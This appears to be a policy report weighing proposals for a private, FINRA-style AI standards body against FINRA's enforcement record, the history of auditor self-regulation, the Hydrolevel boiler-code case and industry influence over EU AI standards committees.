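The best-documented objections from Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg concern the power of their rivals and the harm from delay. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that both men and Elon Musk had met President Trump separately to argue against a body like the one Hassabis proposed. According to a summary by Jeong Seung-pil (정승필, 2026), *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜*, they warned that it would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and preferred to keep the existing rules. Musk had called Hassabis's plan a good starting point in July, so he had either changed his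 mind or disliked how the details were developing.

Accounts of Zuckerberg's role differ. A senior White House official told Business Insider that he objected to the proposed regulator in a phone call with Trump during the week of 17 August. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) adds that Trump had called Zuckerberg, who didn't ask him to abandon the plan. Zuckerberg argued that anyone appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach. If that version is right, he was trying more to influence the regulator than to prevent its creation.

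In an essay that August, Zuckerberg wrote that any policy delaying models by even a month would seriously endanger America's lead over China, according to Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦) in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*. Hassabis's review could take up to 30 days. Yet Zuckerberg has also said, with some pride, that Meta held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safe. The two statements are compatible if companies are better than regulators at judging when a delay is worthwhile, which is the point in dispute.

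Zuckerberg believes customers will enforce safety by avoiding developers that neglect it. He says, "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them". Huang told a conference on the same day that a company should pause if its product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. Zuckerberg's argument is plausible for an agent that ignores its owner's instructions, but less reassuring for one that faithfully helps its owner break into somebody else's network.

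Splitting up the gatekeeper might not satisfy Huang, who sees no need for new laws, or Zuckerberg, who has opposed much weaker oversight. In May, he, Musk and Sacks helped to delay an order that, as Semafor reported, would not have created a formal licensing regime. The voluntary accord that Trump and the AI companies signed in September was closer to what Zuckerberg wanted. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea for it grew out of a conversation he had.

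### The worries of open-weight developers

In July Huang shared an open letter supporting open-weight models. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir were among the first 25 signatories, and more than 50 had signed by the time Cohere joined, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. Cohere said the people who use the technology should control it, or it would become "just another piece of tech oligarchy control".

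Huang and other executives warned that restrictions would weaken cybersecurity and leave power with a few providers of closed models (The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026)). Nvidia also has a commercial reason to favour open models, because cheaper AI could leave customers with more money for chips. Not everyone who signed the letter opposes a gatekeeper; Microsoft, for example, supports compulsory government testing.

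A compulsory test before release would be harder on an open-weight developer than on a company that runs its model on its own servers and can fix or withdraw it later. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so a careful tester would have to assume that they will fail. An open model could therefore fail a test that an equally capable closed model passed.

That might be the right decision if the model could help someone build a weapon. For a less serious danger, it could leave only closed models on the market, and their developers would be paying for the body that made the decision. Hassabis's plan includes board seats for open-source developers, which would at least let them argue for a different test.

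### Why Cato would not copy FINRA

The Cato Institute accepts that AI poses serious risks and that FINRA's example is appealing, but worries that an AI version would have too many roles. One private organisation might write the tests, inspect the labs, investigate failures, judge disputes, certify models and impose fines. Its decisions could be worth billions of dollars to a developer, so companies and courts would demand close government supervision, more appeals and more procedure. Each addition would reduce the speed and flexibility that were the reason for choosing self-regulation. Cato thinks this is roughly what happened to FINRA, and that an AI body would in effect become a federal agency.

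Cato proposes several private evaluators, each specialising in one kind of risk and answering to an agency that already works on it. A developer whose model was good at both hacking and biology would go to two of them. The cyber evaluator would answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the biology evaluator to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models needed testing and set a minimum standard for all evaluators.

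If the biology evaluator found a minor problem, it could grant a provisional certificate and give the developer a deadline to fix it. Either only a federal agency could block a release, or the evaluator's decision to block one would take effect only after a prompt government review. Congress would set the deadlines for that review and decide whether a developer could keep a model on the market, with temporary safeguards, during an appeal. A company that built a model for a single use could skip tests irrelevant to that use, which might help smaller firms.

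The most capable models would benefit least, because their wide range of abilities means developers would need several certificates, and one slow evaluator could hold up the release. Cato also lists loss of control as a real risk, but no existing agency specialises in it. Cato says that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate frontier AI, yet it relies on their expertise to supervise the evaluators. CAISI could fill these gaps, but the more of this work it took on, the more it would resemble the central regulator that Cato wants to avoid.

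### Letting developers choose their verifier

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark have proposed "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete for clients. The government would set a required result, such as a maximum rate of a given kind of accident, and license private firms to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these firms but could choose which, so the firms would compete on price and the quality of their methods. The government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that did badly.

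California's S.B. 813 proposed a voluntary version, in which the state would license independent verification organisations and a developer could ask one of them to certify its model. As an incentive, under the bill's 2025 text, a certificate would help the developer defend itself against lawsuits over injury or property damage.

Competition among verifiers could make testing cheaper for small developers, since a verifier might specialise in serving them. A developer could also switch verifiers if one made a mistake or favoured a rival. However, a developer whose model deserved to fail could also look for a verifier that would pass it.

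Suppose two of three licensed verifiers conclude that a model's safeguards are too weak, but the third is short of clients and passes the model. If the developer needs only one certificate, the third verifier's standard decides the outcome. The other two lose a client and may be more lenient next time. The rating agencies Gomez discusses had the same problem. Bond issuers could choose among three agencies and paid for the ratings, so admitting a fourth would not have removed the incentive to please the customer.

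Cato acknowledges that developers might shop around among evaluators. Besides a minimum federal standard, it suggests that evaluators audit one another's work and that their performance be made public. The government could also assign evaluators at random or require developers to disclose every failed attempt. Random assignment would be the most effective of these, but it would give evaluators less reason to compete on price or quality.

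The government would also struggle to tell a good verifier from a lucky one. If the harm is common, such as small-scale fraud, officials can compare the clients of different verifiers after a few months. But catastrophes are rare, so a verifier that did almost no useful testing might have a perfect record for years. Verifiers would have very few potential clients, and one that worked for two frontier developers could lose half its income by failing one model.

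### Voluntary ratings and existing law

By August, Sacks was promoting a rating system like the Motion Picture Association's for films. He compared a government regulator to a vehicle-licensing office where models would queue for review, according to Zhang, and argued that the film industry's standards had prevented more intrusive government intervention. In early September, the White House was considering both the rating system and the FINRA-style plan. Industry would run either one, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*.

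A voluntary rating would not stop anyone from releasing a model, but it might still create a gatekeeper. If large customers refused to buy unrated models, a single rating organisation would have much of the influence that worries Gomez. Rating a model is also harder than rating a film, because a reviewer can watch a whole film but an evaluator can test only a tiny fraction of what people might ask a model to do.

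*Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang would rather have lawmakers regulate products that use AI. Under such an approach, a company that put a model into a medical device would have to satisfy the medical regulator, and one that put it into a car would have to meet road-safety rules, but nobody would need permission to release the model itself. People who were harmed could sue, and *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that AI companies already face "significant liability".

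This avoids both the gatekeeper and the fixed cost of testing, and it involves no verifier that developers could choose or pressure. It works best when a model causes harm through a recognisable product and the victim can trace what happened. In the Hugging Face case, there was no product yet for a regulator to inspect. Hugging Face could try to sue for its losses, but only after the break-in.

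## How well FINRA has policed its own industry

Supporters of an AI standards body treat FINRA as a working model, while Cato sees it as a warning, so FINRA's record as a regulator matters. Researchers can check part of that record because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories on its BrokerCheck website.

### Brokers who offend again

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used the BrokerCheck website to study about 1.2 million financial advisers registered with FINRA at some point between 2005 and 2015. BrokerCheck sorts the entries on an adviser's record into 23 categories, some of which, such as personal bankruptcy, needn't involve dishonesty. The researchers counted only six as misconduct, including criminal and regulatory findings, dismissals after allegations, and customer complaints that ended in a settlement or an award.

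About 7 percent of advisers had a misconduct record, and about 0.6 percent gained a new entry each year. The median settlement was $40,000. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The paper gives the share of advisers with a record who were repeat offenders as 27 percent in its text and one third in its abstract. If misconduct were spread randomly among advisers, that share would be about 2 percent.

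Employers often took misconduct seriously. About half of the advisers who committed it had left their jobs by the following year, compared with 19 percent of other advisers. But 44 percent of those who left found new jobs in the industry within a year. So of every 100 advisers with new misconduct, roughly 72 stayed in the industry, including 50 who kept their jobs and 22 who joined another firm.

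Firms that hired advisers with records of misconduct tended to already employ more past offenders and to be slower to fire people for new offences. At some large firms, more than one adviser in seven had a record, while at USAA Financial Advisors it was about one in 36. Misconduct was also more common in counties with older and less educated residents. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in customers who don't know they can look up an adviser's past.

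These figures don't show that a government agency would have done better. The researchers found similar patterns among advisers who were also registered with the SEC. Medical malpractice is about as common each year, though spread across far more doctors. The data may also include weak complaints that firms settled because fighting them would cost more, and they leave out misconduct that nobody noticed. The repeat offending is harder to excuse, because FINRA had the offenders' names and the power to bar them.

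### Erasing the record

Some misconduct disappears from BrokerCheck. A broker can ask an arbitrator to remove a customer's complaint if it is false, clearly mistaken, or about something the broker had no part in. According to FINRA's *Expungement Discussion Paper* (2022), removal was intended to be an "extraordinary remedy".

Removal of misconduct allegations from brokers' records has been fairly common. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting misconduct*, found 6,660 requests for removal between 2007 and 2016, about 12 percent of the allegations that customers and firms made in that period. Arbitrators granted 84 percent of the requests they decided on the merits.

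Brokers who had erased a complaint were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, so the erased complaints contained information that customers could have used. This is evidence against the view that applications to erase complaints often succeed because only innocent brokers apply. The cost could discourage other brokers from applying, since most of the brokers whom the researchers asked about it put it at $25,000 to $50,000.

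Honigsberg and Jacob also tested whether having a complaint removed makes brokers behave worse. FINRA randomly generates a list of possible arbitrators for each case, and some arbitrators are more lenient than others, so the researchers could compare similar brokers who got lenient and strict lists. In borderline cases, brokers who won removal later had about 0.31 more years with a new allegation or another removal. Much of the difference came from further removals, so the evidence that erasing complaints leads to more harm to customers is weaker than the main result suggests. Winning removal also made brokers 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm.

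To its credit, FINRA gave the researchers the confidential lists of arbitrators. In 2023 it also tightened the procedure, so that many requests now go to a panel of three specially trained arbitrators who must all agree. The study covers an earlier period, so it can't show whether this change has worked.

A public register of AI incidents could have a similar weakness. Developers would want to challenge embarrassing entries, and a customer who had reported an incident and then settled might have little reason to defend the entry.

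### Reading the enforcement figures

FINRA imposes its heaviest penalties much less often than it did twenty years ago. The earliest figures in the table cover FINRA and its predecessors and come from the *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009). The averages for 2020 to 2024 are calculated from FINRA's *Key Statistics*, and the last column comes from FINRA's annual report for 2025.

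| | Yearly average, 2004–2008 | Yearly average, 2020–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms expelled | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| People barred | 433 | 220 | 187 |
| People suspended | 396 | 340 | 235 |
| Fines | $97 million | $80 million | $78 million |
| Restitution to customers | $105 million | $26 million | $17 million |

The figures for fines are not strictly comparable. For 2024, *Key Statistics* gives $75.6 million and the annual accounts give $65.4 million, partly because FINRA also handles cases on behalf of stock exchanges.

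The industry's shrinkage explains little of the fall in the number of people barred. Between 2008 and 2025, the number of firms fell by about a third, but the number of registered individuals fell only from 665,000 to 630,000. FINRA and its predecessors barred about 6.5 of every 10,000 registered individuals a year in the earlier period, compared with 3 in 2025.

FINRA brought 431 cases in 2025, down from 552 in 2024 and more than 1,300 in 2015, according to a count by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The firm counts cases more narrowly than FINRA does. Total fines rose by 27 percent in 2025 because of a single $26 million fine against the trading app Robinhood. Without that fine, the total would have fallen by 15 percent.

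A rise or fall in the number of FINRA's cases doesn't show on its own whether FINRA is succeeding. A case is counted only if someone breaks a rule, FINRA finds out, and its staff decide to bring formal charges. Suppose brokers commit 10,000 violations a year and FINRA catches a tenth of them, producing 1,000 cases. If violations fell by half and FINRA caught a fifth of them, there would still be 1,000 cases, although customers would be safer.

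Brian Rubin of Eversheds Sutherland attributes part of the decline to a strong stock market, fewer firms, and FINRA's greater willingness to resolve problems without charges. The number of firms fell by only 2 percent in 2025, from 3,249 to 3,184 (ThinkAdvisor, 2026), so that can't explain much of a 22 percent drop in cases. Informal resolution probably explains more. Under its Rapid Remediation Program, FINRA tells firms about certain potential problems so they can fix them outside the enforcement process (FINRA, *Enhancing Enforcement*, 2026). That may protect customers sooner than a long disciplinary case would, but it also makes leniency harder for outsiders to spot.

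FINRA hired two outside experts, the law professor Paul Eckert and the former SEC commissioner Troy Paredes, to review its enforcement programme. In *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program*, Eckert and Paredes (2026) advise FINRA to acknowledge formally that enforcement statistics are an imperfect measure of success and to look for better ones. They did not analyse FINRA's cases. Many of their recommendations would give firms more chances to argue their side before FINRA charges them.

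Government enforcement has also fallen, so the decline is not unique to self-regulation. The SEC brought 313 stand-alone actions in its 2025 financial year, 27 percent fewer than the year before and the lowest number in a decade, according to CIO's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. The SEC supervises FINRA, and it seems unlikely to press FINRA to bring more cases while it is bringing fewer itself.

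### Madoff and Stanford

Rubin's point about the stock market isn't very reassuring, because rising prices can hide fraud as well as prevent complaints. Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme for decades, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. It collapsed in December 2008, and Bowsher and colleagues put investors' losses at about $64 billion.

Madoff also owned an ordinary brokerage, which FINRA and its predecessor examined at least every other year for two decades. FINRA's interim chief executive described those examinations to the Senate the following month (Luparello (2009), in *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). Examiners found no sign of the fraud, but they did find technical faults in the firm's trading and reporting, and FINRA fined it $7,000 in 2005, $8,500 in 2007 and $25,000 in August 2008, four months before the collapse.

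Luparello blamed FINRA's failure to detect Madoff's fraud on gaps in its authority. The fraud took place in Madoff's investment advisory business, and only the SEC and the states could enforce the rules for investment advisers. Madoff ran that business from a separate floor with separate bank accounts, and told FINRA that his brokerage had no customers. In 2006 the SEC made the firm register as an adviser. The registration went into a database that FINRA ran under contract, but FINRA's examiners had no direct access to it.

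FINRA's lack of authority explains only part of its failure to catch Madoff. Bowsher and colleagues found that examiners had seen large, regular payments from Madoff's firm to a related brokerage that was bringing in investors, but had not fully investigated the payments. FINRA also relied almost entirely on what firms told it. Checking Madoff's records against those of outside banks or auditors might have exposed him.

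The SEC missed the fraud too, although it had the authority that FINRA lacked and had received a tip, which it did not share with FINRA. According to Luparello, the only violation the SEC apparently found in 2006 was the failure to register. The SEC (2009) published a review of its own examinations, which concluded that its staff had never obtained trading data from an independent source. If they had, they would probably have discovered that the trades were fictitious.

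The Madoff case is therefore a poor argument for preferring an agency to an SRO, because both trusted the firm's paperwork and the agency had more information. It is a better argument against dividing responsibility so that neither regulator examines the whole firm. Madoff had also sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor in the 1980s and later chaired the board of the Nasdaq stock market. It is hard to know whether his standing in the industry made examiners less suspicious.

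The case of Allen Stanford is more damaging to FINRA because its predecessor received credible warnings, from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, that certificates of deposit from Stanford's offshore bank might be fraudulent. One was a five-page letter from the SEC's Fort Worth office in July 2005, which explained why the returns were "too good to be true". Staff in Dallas cut short their investigation because they doubted that the certificates counted as securities. Stanford's brokerage received a $10,000 fine over its advertising.

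The Dallas staff did not send the SEC's letter to senior managers in Washington until December 2008. By the time the SEC shut the scheme down in February 2009, investors had about $7.2 billion in it, up from roughly $1.5 billion in October 2004. The episode also reflects badly on the SEC, since its own staff had explained the problem more than three years earlier.

Much of this is public because four of FINRA's public governors investigated the failures and published what they found. They recommended checking firms' data against outside sources and supported a plan for a dedicated fraud unit. They also wanted Congress to let FINRA regulate investment advisers, but Congress has not done so.

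### Too lenient or too hard to challenge

Critics who think FINRA is too weak often point to its treatment of large firms. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren says FINRA favours the brokerages that fund it over investors. Whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, who used to run FINRA's enforcement department, has said that some larger brokerages would rather pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than spend what it takes to comply.

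FINRA has also been slow to use some of its powers. It gained the authority to label high-risk firms "restricted" but did not apply the label to any in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

A lack of money probably didn't limit FINRA's enforcement in 2025. That year it approved $150 million in rebates to its member firms, nearly nine times the restitution it ordered for customers. FINRA aims to break even over time, and heavy trading had brought in more fees than it expected, so the rebates were not improper. But it could have spent some of that money on investigations instead.

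Small firms have the opposite complaint. FINRA brought 103 formal actions against them in 2025, 27 percent more than in 2024, while actions against large firms fell by more than 30 percent, according to figures from the law firm CSG Law reported in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026). CSG also calculated that actions against small firms had risen by more than 90 percent since 2020, but FINRA says the increase was much smaller. Small firms may have broken more rules, or large ones may be better at negotiating.

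Other critics object less to FINRA's toughness than to its lack of accountability. Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued in a 2015 paper for the Mercatus Center that FINRA was no longer really a self-regulator. Industry representatives don't control its board, so members can't hold it to account as they could a true industry association. It is also exempt from many of the rules that bind government agencies, such as freedom-of-information law. In September 2025, the Washington Examiner published an article that called FINRA and similar bodies an "administrative state inside the administrative state" and argued for abolishing them.

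FINRA replies that it answers to Congress and the SEC, publishes its accounts, and costs taxpayers nothing. It also argues that its members' expertise improves its rules, and that it can watch trading across the whole market, which no single firm could do. These are reasonable answers to the charge of secrecy, but they are weaker on individual cases because most firms settle. Eckert and Paredes acknowledge that practical constraints can keep a firm from contesting a case through FINRA and the SEC to a federal court.

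Both complaints can be true. A large brokerage can absorb a fine, while a small one may accept a penalty it thinks is unfair because it can't afford years of appeals. The complaints also favour different designs for an AI body. A board with an independent majority should reduce the risk of leniency, but Peirce objects partly to a board that neither the industry nor the voters control.

### How accountants lost control of their own reviews

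Auditors of American public companies went further than brokers in regulating themselves, until Congress stopped them in 2002. Accounting firms checked one another's work through a peer review programme run by their professional association. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding huge debts. At about the same time, Andersen's rival Deloitte completed a peer review of the firm and gave it a clean report.

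The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced peer review of these audits with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board is a private non-profit like FINRA, but the SEC appoints all five of its members and no more than two may be accountants. Its own staff inspect the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years.

Audits seem to have improved. In a 2011 study, Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the reform, and that they were generally worse than those that stayed. The auditors who took over their clients were more willing to warn that a company might fail. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom the board could not inspect because foreign governments kept its inspectors out. Those open to inspection gave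 more of these warnings and reported more weaknesses in companies' financial controls.

These are indirect measures of quality, and Sarbanes-Oxley changed much else at the same time. Lamoreaux's comparison is more convincing because the foreign companies in it were all subject to American listing rules, whether or not their auditors faced inspection. But some of the board's own employees leaked to KPMG confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG used them to improve its files beforehand. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. Hassabis's plan for secret AI tests would create the same temptation, and a leaked test could be worth far more to a developer than the lists were to KPMG.

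Auditing, which four firms dominate, is more like frontier AI than stockbroking is. Its history suggests that companies judge their rivals' work poorly, and that a private body can do better if it has its own inspectors and a board that the industry doesn't choose.

### From brokers to AI developers

FINRA mostly deals with harms that are common enough to count. At the rate Egan and colleagues found, nearly 4,000 advisers gain a new misconduct entry each year, so a reform that halved misconduct would show up quickly. The results of an AI body would be much harder to see. Suppose a careless body left a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and a better one cut it to 0.5 percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90 percent under the careless body and 95 percent under the better one, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence of which kind of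 body the country had.

Acting on past offences would also work less well for frontier AI. FINRA can learn from a broker's first offence and step in before the second, but a frontier developer's first serious failure might be catastrophic.

Madoff and Stanford are the closest that FINRA has come to the rare disasters an AI body would exist to prevent, and in both cases it imposed small fines while missing the fraud. Two failures are a small sample, and nobody can count the frauds that examinations have deterred. Still, an AI body could easily make the same mistakes. Google's FARO would rely at first on developers' own statements and a yearly audit of their procedures. A body that tested models only before release would know little about how a company used them internally, much as FINRA knew little about Madoff's advisory business. It could guard against this by checking a developer's account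 against outside evidence, such as a cloud provider's records of the computing power the developer used.

An AI standards body would have few members, which would make close supervision easier. At the end of 2008, FINRA's main examination group had about 560 examiners for some 4,800 firms, and no single employee ever knew of all the warnings about Stanford. An AI body could assign a whole team to each developer and keep every complaint about it in one place.

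An AI standards body would also need ways to judge its own work without waiting for a disaster. It could hide known flaws in a model and see whether the body's testers found them. It could also record how long a serious warning took to reach someone with the power to act. In Stanford's case, that took more than three years.

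## Whether the regulated companies would control the working groups

FINRA's worst failures came when its examiners did not follow up on what they had seen. An AI standards body could also fail earlier, while its working groups were writing the rules. These committees draft each standard or test before a board votes on it, and they would probably include engineers from frontier developers because those engineers know the most about the models. Critics fear capture, in which a rule-maker comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public.

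Companies can influence a working group without capturing it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, use the word "capture" only when industry influence leads to a policy that goes against the public interest. An engineer who points out that a proposed test can't work influences the rule but also improves it. The definition is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about what the public interest requires. When Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals.

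*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three are true of frontier AI.

### The decisions a company can influence

A safety rule depends on decisions about what counts as a harm, which models the rule covers, how to test them and what the wording means in a disputed case. Somebody also has to hire the people who do this work and pay for it. A company that gets the outcome it wants on one of these decisions may not need to influence the others.

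Gondwe (2026) argues in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that Google has already tried to settle what counts as a harm. Google's white paper proposes creating the FARO to deal with serious threats such as cyberattacks and dangerous biological research. It would leave most harms from ordinary chatbots and automated decisions to existing consumer, employment, privacy and copyright law. Gondwe objects that those laws usually require a specific act, an identifiable victim and a responsible institution. A local newspaper might lose readers and advertising because chatbots summarise its reporting, even if no single summary breaks the law. Even a fully independent FARO board would have no reason to look at the newspaper's problem.

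Like Google's proposal, California's S.B. 53 and the July FRONTIER Act concentrate on catastrophes, and a body that tried to cover copyright and hiring as well might do everything badly. Gondwe has a stronger point about Google's wish for the FARO to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race". That would require the regulator to protect companies' release schedules. Google also suggests that other countries could accept the FARO's approval without repeating its evaluation, so a narrow American definition of harm could spread to countries that had no part in writing it.

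The choice of which models to cover can matter as much as how strict the test is, because the test doesn't apply to models that aren't covered. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described companies trying to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising the computing threshold for an advanced model.

Companies can also gain influence more slowly, through hiring and funding. They have paid for some technical posts in the US government that had no public funding. Experts expected the officials who wrote the first AI rules to be in great demand as lobbyists. University researchers often depend on companies for money or computing power, so an academic could join a working group as an independent expert while relying on one of its member companies to support their next research project.

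### Why a public majority may not be enough

Thomas and Hassabis both want independent members to outnumber industry members on the board. But the board would vote on the drafts it receives, so this majority would be less useful if company staff had written all of them.

Suppose a working group of company engineers drafts the first rule on how long outside experts must spend trying to break a model's safeguards. The independent governors want 1,000 hours and the companies want 200. The group proposes 200 and says that anything longer would be impractical. If the board can only accept or reject the draft, the independent governors vote for it, because rejecting it would leave no requirement. The companies get the rule they wanted even though they are a minority on the board.

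Political scientists call this agenda control. It works less well once a rule exists. If the same group later proposed cutting the requirement to 100 hours, the independent governors could vote no and keep it at 200. An independent majority is therefore better at protecting an existing rule than at getting a strong one adopted. With AI, even an unchanged rule can become weaker, because 200 hours might be enough for this year's model and far too little for the next.

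The governors could avoid the trap by amending the draft or ordering another. To do that sensibly, they would need to know whether 1,000 hours was impractical, and the company engineers might be the only people who could tell them. Thomas's plan to let the government supervisor write a rule when the industry's draft is inadequate has the same weakness unless the supervisor has good engineers of its own.

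### The boiler committee

Companies can also control how a rule is interpreted, even when nobody objects to the rule itself. This happened at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a private body whose boiler code 46 states had adopted. The code required every heating boiler to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell too low, because a boiler without enough water can explode.

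McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won one of its major customers, Brooklyn Union Gas. Hydrolevel's device had a short time delay, which prevented bubbles and surges in the water from shutting off the boiler unnecessarily.

John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and some colleagues met with the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurance company. Together they planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin both helped write the letter, but another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it.

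ASME passed the letter to Hardin to answer, not knowing that he had helped write it. Its procedures let a subcommittee chairman reply without consulting the other members as long as the reply was "unofficial". Hardin wrote that a time delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. The reply went out on ASME's letterhead, signed by a staff member, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed it to potential customers as evidence that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe.

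Hydrolevel found out some months later and demanded a correction. ASME then explained that a time delay was acceptable if the device still cut off the fuel soon enough, but many customers continued to avoid the product. James's part in the letter came out only in a Senate hearing a few years later. Hydrolevel sued and went bankrupt before the trial, according to Hoke's *Standards and anti competitive behavior the Hydrolevel case* (2011). McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. ASME fought on and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court, which held in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982) that ASME was liable under antitrust law for what its volunteers had done in its name. The judgment against it was $4.5 million.

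Two people in the right positions were able to shape how ASME, which had more than 90,000 members, interpreted its code, without changing the code or winning a vote. An AI standards body would constantly be asked to interpret its rules, because the rules would be new and the technology would keep changing. A developer might ask whether a particular way of monitoring users counts as an adequate safeguard, knowing that only its rival relies on that method. If the rival's competitors chaired the working group, they could give a cautious-sounding answer that drove away the rival's largest customers.

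Hydrolevel's experience is evidence that companies can use safety standards against competitors, but not that they make standards too weak, which is the bigger worry about frontier AI. Hoke reports that ASME and other standards bodies have since come to emphasise consensus on interpretations as well as on the standards themselves, which makes it harder for one person to speak for everyone. This reform would help with both problems.

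### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The EU already has private committees writing detailed AI rules under government supervision. Its AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to manage workers, and leaves the technical details to two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Their joint AI committee is JTC 21. If the European Commission approves a standard, the law presumes that a company following it has met the corresponding requirement.

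CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to make one by searching LinkedIn and other public sources for people who mentioned working on the committee. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people. Corporations employed 54 of them and consultancies another 24, together 55 percent. Universities and think tanks accounted for 16 percent and civil society for 9 percent. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European firms, but a few large American companies had several people each, including Microsoft and IBM with four each.

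This count is rough. The Commission said there were more than 200 experts, so the search missed at least a quarter of them, and Corporate Europe Observatory couldn't confirm that everyone who claimed to be a member was one. Consultants and company staff may also be keener than civil servants to advertise such work on LinkedIn, which would exaggerate industry's share, though the Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias.

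The European Commission has given two different accounts of who participates. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025) acknowledged that most participants came from industry and said that technical standards needed their input. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. That figure came from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, and the results are on an internal platform that the public can't see.

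The two counts may differ because the membership changed or because they treat consultants differently. Without the 24 consultants, the corporate share in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample falls from 55 to 38 percent. If some consultants described themselves as independent in the questionnaire, that alone could turn an industry majority into a minority. A consultant might have no stake in the outcome or might be working for Amazon, and JTC 21 doesn't require consultants to disclose their clients publicly.

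Headcounts are also a poor measure of who writes the standards. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people there kept track of the work and at most five wrote standards. Another expert described seeing people from seven countries support the same position in a meeting, then realising they all had the same line manager. National delegations cast the votes, and large companies can join the national standards body in every country where they have an office. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three of the delegations.

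A dispute over one standard shows both the influence of companies and its limits. According to an expert who sat on both the international committee and its European counterpart, JTC 21, large technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing the quality of AI systems. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international standard was also the editor of the European one. The AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights, but the international standard covers risks to an organisation, so a company following it could have weighed harm to people against its own profits.

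The Commission did its job as supervisor by ruling the international standard unsuitable, but the argument had delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay, though none offered proof.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the late standards, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness, reports that these included publishing standards without a separate formal vote and giving unfinished drafts to small groups of experts who were already active. CEN and CENELEC promised that the standards would still be inclusive. But companies can most easily spare staff for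 years of standards work, so choosing experts who are already active may give companies more weight.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission wasn't ensuring a transparent or balanced process. In April 2026 the Ombudsman was still concerned that the public couldn't see JTC 21's agendas, minutes or membership (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026)). The final decision, on 25 November, found no maladministration, because the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before approving it and is trying to increase civil society's role (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026)). The Ombudsman still suggested ways for the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open.

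### The EU code of practice

Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired the groups that drafted the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models. Companies had an advisory role. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the European Commission received 430 written submissions.

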